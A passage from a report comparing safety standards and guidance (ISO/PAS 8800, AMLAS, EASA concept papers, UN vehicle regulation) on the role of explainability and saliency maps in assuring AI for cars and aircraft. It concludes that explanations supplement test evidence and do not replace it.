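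| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Saliency maps as a training measure, in the August 2024 draft | Mainly developers, judging by that placement | The developer's own argument |
| AMLAS | Voluntary guidance | Optional safety requirement; a factor in choosing a model | Users and domain experts | Experts evaluate the explanations |
| York's interpretability guidance | Voluntary guidance | Support for design, verification and investigation | Developers, users and investigators | None given |
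| EASA's concept papers | Guidance for aviation applicants, not rules | Part of AI assurance and of human factors | Engineers and investigators; separately, pilots and other users | Applicant documents the methods and ensures validity for users |

A binding rule for cars is more likely to come from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations apply in the countries that adopt them. Drafts of the UN regulation on automated driving systems combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. A developer who relied on explanations would then have to defend them in the safety case, as under UL 4600.

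None of the guidance provides a way for an explanation to replace test evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 requires testing of both the component and the integrated system. EASA treats explainability as an addition to learning assurance. AMLAS requires developers to support each safety requirement with testing, formal verification or both. They may then add other approaches if they justify them. A saliency map could be one of these additions.

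The nearest thing to an exception is an AMLAS requirement for interpretability itself, such as one that a remote operator can understand why the car has stopped. Experts would verify it by testing the explanations, and a good result would show only that operators can understand them. The developer would still need road, track or simulator results to show that the car stops when it should.
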